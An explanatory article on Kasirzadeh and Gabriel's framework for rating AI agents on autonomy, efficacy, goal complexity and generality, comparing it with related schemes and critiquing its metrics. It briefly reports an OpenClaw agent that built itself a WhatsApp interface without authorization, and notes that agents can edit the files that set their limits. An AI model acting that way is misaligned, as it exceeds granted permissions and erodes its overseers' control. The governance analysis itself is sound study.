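# Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework for characterizing AI agents

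## The paper, its two versions and its definition of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting on its environment with limited outside control. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for decades to describe systems such as game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars. Most newer agents start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can serve many purposes, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Developers then add scaffolding, which is software such as tools, memory and planning loops that lets the model act as well as answer. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants help baking a chocolate cake tonight. The agent works out the ingredients, finds sellers and arranges delivery, along with a printed recipe. The user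 is the agent's principal, a term from economics for the person, group or other system that an agent acts for and that may direct or stop it.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a way to describe AI agents for the people who must oversee them. They rate an agent on four scales: autonomy (how far it acts without direction or oversight from its principal), efficacy (how much it can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is), goal complexity (how intricate a goal it can pursue) and generality (how many kinds of task or domain it can handle). An agent's four ratings for a particular deployment make up its "agentic profile".

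### Authors, versions and aim

Atoosa Kasirzadeh works at Carnegie Mellon University and did part of the research as visiting faculty at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind in London. Alphabet companies built two of the four systems the paper profiles, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car. The other two are ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use.

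Kasirzadeh and Gabriel posted the preprint on 30 April 2025. A revised version, "Agentic profiles for effective AI governance", came out in *Nature* in August 2026. *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, calls it an opinion article. The new abstract, reproduced by the research digest The Living Library, differs from the old one mainly in its last sentence, which now promises developers, policymakers and the public more. Agentic profiles give them "guidance for effective AI governance", where the 2025 framework gave them an "opportunity to develop governance approaches". Both versions use the same four dimensions.

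Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue against holding all AI agents to one standard. An agent that only executes a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that chooses its own steps may need strict safety checks and monitoring. They argue that a single standard would either put needless barriers in front of the first or leave dangerous gaps around the second. Existing schemes help only in part. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation only in vehicles, while the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sort systems by overall risk and could take more account of what is particular to agents. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) gives the example of two systems that are both called agents, one that can only place stones on a simulated board and another that can call payment services, operate a computer or even control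 physical devices. A rule that only separates agents from non-agents would treat them alike.

The same confusion can affect buyers. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares how leading firms define agents and finds that autonomy is the only requirement they share. The firms apply even that requirement differently. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to count them as rudimentary agents. A defense agency that asks vendors for "agentic capabilities" may therefore receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than the agency realizes.

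### From seven definitions to four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their account on seven definitions from computer science. Three date from the 1990s: Russell and Norvig's textbook (1995), a taxonomy by Franklin and Graesser (1997) and a chapter by Wooldridge (1999). The other four date from the era of large language models and include one by Shavit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel group phrases that describe the same feature and arrive at four "core constitutive properties" of AI agency, which become the four scales.

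Three examples show how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel relate earlier definitions of an agent to efficacy, goal complexity, autonomy and generality. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser's autonomous agent senses and acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Shavit and colleagues describe systems whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behavior in advance. All three definitions describe something that acts, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link to efficacy. They link the agenda and the goals to goal complexity. For autonomy, they cite Franklin and Graesser's term "autonomous agent" and the actions described in the other two definitions. They treat behavior that nobody specified in advance as a sign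 of higher degrees of generality.

The cited texts support what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say about efficacy, but they give less support to the claim that every definition includes autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Russell and Norvig as part of the evidence, but the 1995 sentence mentions only perceiving and acting, so even a thermostat would satisfy it. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, quote a later edition of the same textbook, where an agent "lacks autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. So for Russell and Norvig, an agent can lack autonomy and still be an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also cite the 1995 sentence for goal-directedness, although it doesn't mention a goal.

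Most of the seven definitions require an agent to have goals, but none requires the goals to be complex. Wooldridge accepts any objective a designer sets, however quickly the system meets it, while Shavit and colleagues look for effort over a long period. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognize this difference and resolve it by treating complexity as a matter of degree. That is sensible for comparing agents, but it is their own proposal, and the definitions do not establish it. They also sort the definitions rather loosely, using a single phrase from Masterman and colleagues (2024), about executing goals "over multiple iterations", as evidence for efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

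None of the four properties refers to a mind. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in describing a standard view of agency, on which an agent needs mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these must cause its intentional actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drop this requirement in a footnote. Their example is a robot that crosses a room and does complex goal-directed work there without humanlike beliefs about the room. They give little argument beyond the example, but one reason to drop the requirement is that an overseer can observe what a system does and what changes as a result, and a wrong action does the same damage whether or not mental states caused it. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) also drops the requirement because, it says, talk of machines with mental representations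 remains speculative. According to Fourie, a profile records how much agentic capacity a system has but does not settle what type of agent it is, in particular whether the law could treat it as an agent without anyone regarding it as a moral one.

### Generality and the "multiple domains" clause

The 2025 preprint characterizes AI agents as systems that can pursue goals through increasingly complex and "impactful" action in "multiple domains", with little outside control. The limited outside control corresponds to autonomy, "impactful" to efficacy, and "multiple domains" to generality. Read literally, the requirement of multiple domains excludes two of the paper's four examples. AlphaGo plays only Go, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it the lowest generality rating that a working system could receive. They also describe Waymo's car as confined to the transportation domain. They introduce the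 four examples with the phrase "AI agent or proto-agent", which might have allowed AlphaGo to count as something short of an agent, but a page later they call it "a specialized AI agent" without qualification.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat generality as a constitutive property of agents, but they concede that not every definition they survey explicitly includes it. This is awkward, because a system should not be able to lose a constitutive property and still be an agent. They apply this test elsewhere, writing that an entity is not an agent if it cannot influence an environment or pursues no goal, but they do not say the same of an entity with only one skill. The zero point of the generality scale does not exclude such an entity either, because it stands for a system that can perform no task in any domain, and anything that pursues a goal with some effect is already above that level.

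Other writers define agents without requiring breadth. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) requires only perception, action and goal-directedness in an entity that sits inside a larger system. Shavit and colleagues say that "agenticness", their word for the degree to which a system is agentic, is conceptually distinct from the generality of its capabilities, though greater generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent. This is in tension with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's citation of the Shavit definition as an instance of high generality. However, Shavit and colleagues do not fully separate the two, since their account of goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system can achieve.

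Generality is therefore better treated as a way to distinguish between agents than as a requirement for being one. It is still worth rating, because a broad agent can carry risks from one sector into another.

The *Nature* article appears to have fixed the definition. According to 凤凰网, it refers to action across one or more domains, so AlphaGo and Waymo's car now qualify, and the clause no longer excludes anything that acts. The derivation may not have changed to match. The press report lists the elements that recur across the seven definitions as perceiving an environment, pursuing goals, acting, and some freedom from step-by-step control. It does not mention breadth there, yet it then presents all four of the framework's properties as common ground.

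*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) both adopt the older "multiple domains" definition. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew partly on the preprint for the four conditions a product must meet to enter *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 deployed products. One condition is generality, meaning versatility across related tasks, which excludes products with a single narrow function. This is reasonable for an index of general-purpose products, but as a definition of an agent it would exclude AlphaGo, as the older wording did.

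### Earlier lists, and Bent's case for a threshold

Researchers had divided agency into parts that vary by degree before 2025. Chan and colleagues named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: underspecification (the system can reach a goal without instructions on how), directness of impact (its actions affect the world without a human intervening), goal-directedness and long-term planning. They declined to give a yes-or-no definition because disciplines use the word so differently. Shavit and colleagues also saw no clear line between "agents" and a model like GPT-4, and split agenticness into four components. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) summarizes a similar idea to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles from philosophy, Leonard Dung's "agency profile", which combines goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy,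 planning and intentionality.

Brinnae Bent of Duke University published *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Bent proposes three requirements that a system must meet to count as an agent. It must change its environment in a measurable and persistent way. It must pursue goals through multi-step planning and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep an updated representation of the state of its environment that persists between interactions. Bent grades only systems that meet all three requirements, placing them at a threshold, intermediate or advanced level on five dimensions.

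| Proposal | What it grades | What a system needs to count as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | No fixed minimum |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution | No fixed minimum |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A general definition; some goal and some influence on an environment |
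| Bent | Environmental interaction, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, autonomy | Environmental impact, goal-directed behavior, state awareness |

The lists overlap considerably, but the same machine can be classified differently under each. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, such a robot would presumably be an agent with high autonomy, some efficacy and very little generality. Shavit and colleagues grade adaptability and Bent grades learning, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no scale for either. They also have no scale for Bent's temporal coherence, the ability to stay consistent over time through memory, and instead treat memory as something that raises goal complexity. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*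 (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found the term "temporal coherence" only in Bent's work, although other authors discuss memory under different names.

Bent's threshold excludes simple chatbots because they lack meaningful effects on their environment, react to the immediate input and keep no lasting state. It would probably also exclude ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a full profile. Bent insists on a threshold because researchers who test "agents" under different assumptions produce results that nobody can compare, and because lawmakers may adopt an obsolete or incomplete definition.

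Her own examples show how hard it is to separate agents from other systems. She rules out static expert systems partly because they cannot learn, although learning is not one of the three requirements, and she accepts as an agent a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot improve through experience. Language models with tools may or may not qualify, depending on how they are implemented.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mostly avoid these disputes over what counts as an agent, and 凤凰网 describes the *Nature* article as replacing the search for a simple dividing line with a profile of each system. This works where a rule can be based on the ratings, for example by imposing one duty for high autonomy and another for high efficacy. Where a statute or contract only uses the term "AI agent", someone still has to decide which systems it covers, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the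 term has no standard definition.

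## Autonomy and efficacy: how freely an agent acts and how much it can change

Of the framework's four scales, autonomy and efficacy most directly affect how closely people should watch an agent and what safeguards it needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the autonomy scale from one for self-driving cars and build the efficacy scale from two simpler rankings.

### The six levels of autonomy

The autonomy levels follow those of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which run from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the car never needs a driver.

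| Level | AI agent | Vehicle at the same SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | The human performs all driving tasks |
| A.1, restricted | Can do one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | A single automated system assists the driver |
| A.2, partial | Can do a range of automated tasks; the principal must stay engaged and ready to take control | Combined automated functions; the driver must stay engaged |
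| A.3, intermediate | Can do most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions | The car can handle all driving under certain conditions; the driver must be ready to take control |
| A.4, high | Can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances do not hold | The car does all the driving under specific conditions, with no driver intervention |
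| A.5, full | Can do all tasks without oversight or control | The car does all the driving under all conditions |

The analogy with self-driving cars is weakest at the highest level. A level 5 car can drive anywhere, but a passenger or operator might still be able to stop it, whereas no one oversees or controls an A.5 agent. "All tasks" is also much clearer for a car, which has one job, than for a general assistant. Before deciding whether an assistant does "the majority of tasks" independently, someone has to choose which tasks to count.

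Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think periodic review may be enough for A.1 agents, whose actions are predictable and tightly constrained, while A.4 agents may need continuous monitoring and override protocols that let people step in. They don't specify measures for A.2 and A.3 agents, beyond the general rule that oversight should increase with autonomy.

The *Nature* article seems to go further. According to 凤凰网, it calls for action logs, hard-coded stop conditions and an emergency shutdown for highly autonomous systems. In its example, an agent controlling a power grid misjudges a voltage fluctuation and could reroute power wrongly several times before its supervisor understands the first alarm. An override is little use at that speed, so the article also calls for someone to verify that the humans in charge have the time, information and authority to take over.

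Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider A.5 a desirable goal, because the principal loses control. They make an exception only if the agent's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned and significantly limited. Such an agent could do little good or harm outside its contained environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), who make no such exception in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Mitchell and her co-authors at the AI company Hugging Face reviewed agent products and earlier research, and concluded that risks to people rise as users give up control. For example, an inaccurate model that only picks tools may pick the wrong one, but in a multi-step agent each mistake can lead to others. Mitchell and her colleagues prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

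The two papers, however, mean different things by "fully autonomous". Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much of a program's flow the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints". A trading program with fixed rules and no supervisor would be low on that scale but could be A.5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. A coding agent whose user approves every command might be near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale and fairly low on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Mitchell and colleagues' objection to full autonomy therefore doesn't apply straightforwardly to A.5.

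### What an agent can do and what it may do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define each autonomy level from A.1 to A.4 by what the system *can* do and how closely the principal is involved. These two criteria can give different levels for the same agent. Suppose a company has an agent that could handle a whole procurement process but makes it ask permission before every step. The agent might be A.4 based on its ability, but it is closer to A.1 based on how closely it is supervised.

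This matters because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the rating to decide how much oversight an agent needs. If close supervision lowers the rating, and a low rating calls for only periodic review, the company could use the rating to justify removing the supervision that produced it. To avoid this circularity, an assessor would have to rate what the agent could do without supervision, or make the rating valid only while the existing supervision stays in place.

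Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, separate the two questions by treating autonomy as a design decision. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the user's role:

- **L1, operator:** the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
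- **L3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for feedback and preferences.
- **L4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is blocked or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
- **L5, observer:** the user can watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but nothing more.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the autonomy levels by changing only the design of an agent, keeping its tools and the user's request the same. The request is for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the agent suggests search queries while the user does the research. At L5, it delivers the finished report with its own data analysis. They also describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background without supervision. It is highly autonomous but can change almost nothing.

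Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in the test that Feng and colleagues propose. In this "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a user gives more and more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. But an agent can fail alone because its developers made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough at the work. The test would assign a lower level in either case, so the level reflects capability as well as autonomy.

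Feng and colleagues' other proposal, an "autonomy certificate", fits the design view better. A third party would certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. They concede that a lower level does not guarantee lower risk. If an L4 agent needs only one click of approval to do what an L5 agent does alone, the two are about equally risky, especially when a disengaged user approves everything.

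A company can also rate an agent's capability and its permitted autonomy separately, as in the scheme that *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes for ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent is technically able to do, which sets a ceiling. They then choose how much autonomy to allow below that ceiling, considering the possible damage and whether someone could undo it. A coding agent's changes to a source-control repository can be reversed, for instance, unlike commands to an industrial chemical process. Zheng, Dong and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the lowest three of their five permission levels.

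Lahiri (2026), in *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, adds behavior as a third element. An agent's architecture determines what it can do, its permissions determine what it may do, and its behavior is what it actually does. Lahiri compares this to a car that can reach 200 km/h but has a limiter set at 120. A software agent, however, may be able to edit the file that sets its limits. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, stores its standing instructions as plain text in a folder it can write to. In one case Lahiri describes, an OpenClaw agent set up to communicate over Telegram received a message on WhatsApp and built itself a useful WhatsApp interface without instruction or authorization.

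An autonomy rating based on permissions can therefore go out of date without any decision by the developer. Lahiri proposes putting lasting limits outside the agent's reach, in audit trails and review boards. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of AI regulation, objects to autonomy levels altogether. It proposes that regulators instead audit the developer's choices, such as which functions an agent can call and what its sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) blocks. An assessor would need those facts even to assign an A.3 or A.4 rating, which is largely guesswork without them.

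### How autonomous deployed agents are

Staufer and colleagues used Feng and colleagues' levels to rate the 30 products in their index as of the end of 2025, and the ratings differ sharply by product type.

| Type of product | Number in the index | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise workflow platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 while a customer designs an agent; often L3 to L5 once it is running |

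Many products span several levels. A product may be at L1 in ordinary chat and reach L3 to L5 in its "deep research" mode. HubSpot's Breeze agents are at L1 to L3 during design and at L5 when a database change triggers them. A single rating per product would hide these differences, which supports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's decision to rate deployments.

Staufer and colleagues also found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented stop option for four others that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). Five agents gave users little chance to intervene during a task. Four browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as payments. These figures describe documented design, because the team used public information and did not test how the agents behaved. Some agents may therefore have stop options that are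 not documented.

The index also shows how hard it is to translate between scales. It included only products with at least A.3 autonomy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, a level that Staufer and colleagues equate with L2. But an A.3 agent does most tasks itself and asks for input on critical decisions, which sounds more like L3, where the user is a consultant.

### Building the efficacy matrix

An agent's autonomy is a poor indicator of how much damage it could do, as the calculator agent shows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess this potential with the efficacy scale, which ranks both the agent's causal impact and how much its environment matters to human life and well-being.

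Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish four degrees of causal impact. An *observation-only* agent changes nothing. A *constrained* (or "minor impact") agent has effects that are typically local and temporary. An agent with *intermediate* impact makes substantial, lasting changes across several parts of the environment, and one with *comprehensive* impact approaches full control.

They then distinguish three environments. A *simulated* environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a *mediated* environment the agent affects the real world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a *physical* environment it handles tangible objects without a human in between, and the effects may be irreversible. Together the two rankings give the efficacy level:

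| Causal impact (rank) | Simulated (1) | Mediated (2) | Physical (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only (0) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained (1) | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate (2) | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive (3) | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Outside the top row, the efficacy level in each cell equals the impact rank plus the environment rank, minus one. For example, intermediate impact in a physical environment gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give neither this formula nor the rank numbers in parentheses.

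Adding ranks assumes that the steps are equal in size, so that moving from a simulation to a mediated environment matters exactly as much as moving from constrained to intermediate impact. But the ranks only show that a physical environment is more consequential than a mediated one, not by how much. If physical environments counted as 5 instead of 3, the order of environments would be the same, but a robot with constrained impact would outrank an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation, whereas both are E.3 in the published table. Multiplying the ranks would be just as defensible and would produce the row of zeros without a special rule. It would also put intermediate impact in a mediated environment (2 × 2 = 4) above the other two E.3 cells (3 × 1 and 1 × 3).

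Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call these values heuristics. They say the weights may need adjusting and suggest adding speed, scale or reversibility. Scale seems the most pressing addition. They write that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy", but the matrix doesn't account for the number of users.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's safety requirements for efficacy depend more on an agent's environment than on its overall efficacy level. Agents confined to simulations may need only basic controls, while agents that reach the physical world need comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments. An E.3 agent could fall under either rule, so a regulator would do better to record both ranks than their sum. E.5 systems, such as fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure, need the strictest oversight. 凤凰网 reports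 that the *Nature* article makes a similar division, in which assessors of low-efficacy simulated systems need to consider only digital risks such as data contamination and escape from the sandbox.

### The missing environment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy with two financial systems, one that can only recommend trades and one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The first operates in a mediated environment, since a person decides whether to buy. The second does not fit any of the framework's three types of environment. Its environment is not mediated, because no human translates its output into action. It is also not physical, because the system moves no tangible objects, or simulated, because the money is real.

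The same gap affects agents that send email, delete files or change a live database. Such agents make up much of the current market, because Staufer and colleagues included only products that can write to a computer and choose their own tools. An assessor who calls such an agent's environment mediated will rate the agent one level lower than one who calls it physical, and may also apply the lighter safety rules.

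Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in how long changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others. A large market trade persists, is hard to undo and affects other traders, so by those criteria it belongs near the physical end. A fourth column for direct digital action would make this explicit, but it would need its own range, because such actions vary from renaming a file to emptying a bank account. Judging by 凤凰网's account, the *Nature* article keeps the same three environments.

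### Empowerment as a measure of impact

To put a number on an agent's control, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest "empowerment", a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a line can carry. Here the agent "sends" an action and "receives" an observation:

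empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later observation and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much the observation reveals about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action reliably leads to its own result, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results.

A robot in the middle of a long corridor can step left, step right or stay put, and can observe where it ends up. These three distinguishable results give it an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If there is a wall on its left, stepping left and staying put lead to the same place, so its empowerment falls to 1 bit. If someone bolts it to the floor, its empowerment is 0. Over two moves in the open corridor, it can reach five positions, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Unreliable actions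 lower empowerment. For example, a two-setting switch that does the opposite of what the agent chose 10% of the time provides only about 0.53 bits.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the measure runs from 0 to 1. They call an agent constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive from 0.67 up. But the original measure can exceed 1, as the robot in the open corridor shows. Fitting it to their range requires dividing by a maximum, and they don't say which one.

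The score depends on the choice of divisor. Dividing the robot's 1.58 bits by the most that its three actions could yield, also 1.58, gives a score of 1, so a robot that can step left and right would count as a comprehensive-impact agent. Dividing by the capacity needed to reach any of 1,000 positions in the corridor, about 9.97 bits, gives 0.16, which is constrained. Because the scale is logarithmic, the cut-offs are also unevenly spaced in terms of the positions an agent can reach. With the second divisor, an agent would count as intermediate once it could reach about 10 of the 1,000 positions and as comprehensive at about 100. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no reason for placing the boundaries at thirds.

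Empowerment also has a deeper problem that a better divisor would not fix: it counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of how much they matter. An agent that can set a lamp to any of 1,024 colors has 10 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can only switch a hospital's power on or off has 1 bit. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does connect empowerment to the reward an agent can expect, but it assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, which is not true of real consequences.

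Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix also ranks environments, which is supposed to account for the importance that empowerment leaves out. But the ranking is too coarse to separate the lamp from the hospital switch, since both are physical. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense, so harm to a third party adds nothing to the score if the agent can't sense it. An assessor can choose different sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. If it registered the hospital's power supply and ignored the lamp's color, the hospital switch would correctly score higher than the lamp, but only because the assessor had already decided what was important.

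## Goal complexity and generality: how intricate and how varied its tasks can be

The remaining two scales describe the work an agent can take on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce goal complexity with the intuition that turning off a light is easier than finding a life partner or setting the right interest rate for a national economy. They compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder as the route gets longer, the junctions offer more choices, or the traveler has to do several things at once.

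### The six levels of goal complexity

A school trip can illustrate each level.

| Level | What the agent can do | School-trip example |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0, none | Pursues no goal, so it is not an agent | A calendar displays the date of the trip |
| GC.1, minimal | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | Sends the permission form to every parent |
| GC.2, low | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Hires a coach by collecting quotes, comparing them and booking |
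| GC.3, intermediate | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Organizes the whole trip as a set of separate bookings and forms |
| GC.4, high | Breaks a complex goal into many subgoals, possibly hard in themselves, that it must balance and put in order | Organizes the trip on a tight budget, when the museum's free slots, the coach's hours and the teachers' timetables all affect one another |
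| GC.5, unbounded | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | Told only to interest pupils in local history, decides whether a trip is a good idea and starts projects nobody asked for |

To explain how an agent splits a goal, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turn to hierarchical planning, a technique from the 1970s that arranges goals in layers. For the trip, the layers might look like this:

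- **Strategic:** take 40 pupils to the city museum on a Friday in May.
- **Tactical:** reserve a museum slot, hire a coach and collect permission forms.
- **Operational, for the coach:** email three companies for quotes, discard any coach with fewer than 45 seats or no wheelchair lift, book the cheapest one left and pay the deposit.

The agent stops splitting the goal into subgoals when it reaches actions it can carry out directly, such as sending an email. The subgoals barely interact at GC.3 but do at GC.4. For example, if the museum has only a 9 a.m. slot, the coach must leave earlier and may cost more, which would leave less money for lunch.

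The rating depends a good deal on how an assessor describes the goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo GC.2 because it pursues one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves. They rate Waymo's car GC.4 because it pursues its main goal, safe transportation, through subgoals such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles. But a Go player could also list subgoals, such as securing territory and defending weak groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also use Go to illustrate their maze comparison, since its possible variations outnumber the atoms in the universe, and that comparison would put Go near the top of the scale.

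GC.5 is also hard to apply because it combines two very different abilities, interpreting vague objectives and generating new goals without limit. Any chat assistant that can handle "make this letter sound better" can interpret a vague objective, but generating new goals without limit is much rarer and more worrying. The scale has no clear place for an agent that handles vague requests well but never sets its own goals.

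### Ways to measure a goal

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several measures of goal complexity but don't say which values would correspond to which level. One measure is the number of competing objectives. Their example is a drone that must search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. This count depends on how the goal is worded, because a designer could combine all three objectives into one weighted score without changing the problem.

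They also treat constraints as a source of complexity, since "achieve X without letting Y happen" requires more than X alone. Constraints often do make a goal harder, but they can also make it easier by ruling out wrong options. Each extra clue in a sudoku, for example, is a constraint that usually makes the puzzle easier.

For description length, they propose Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description:

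K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is a description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it, U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for U and |p| is its length. No algorithm can compute K for every x, so an assessor could only estimate it. A more serious problem is that a goal with a short description can be harder to achieve than one with a long description. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing it well is hard. A shopping list of 500 unrelated items takes longer to write out, but buying them is straightforward.

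Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the goal state is. Like empowerment, it reflects how many possibilities there are but not how hard each is to achieve, so a courier robot with 1,024 equally likely addresses scores higher than a diplomat who must get one of two equally likely treaties signed.

The last measure is plan length, the number of steps a task requires, judged against what people typically need. It is the only measure supported by a large body of data, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link it to the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

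### METR's time horizon

An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data between formats took 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom graphics-chip code took eight hours.

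Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025 attempt them. They then fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 would have a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. For 80% success the left side is log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to about 13 minutes. That fivefold drop is close to what Kwa and colleagues found for real models.

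In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. Recent progress has been faster. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling about every three and a half months. By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well, and METR warned in its explainer, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially,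 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to count steps, which the horizon doesn't measure, since a person can spend an hour on one difficult step or on 200 easy ones.

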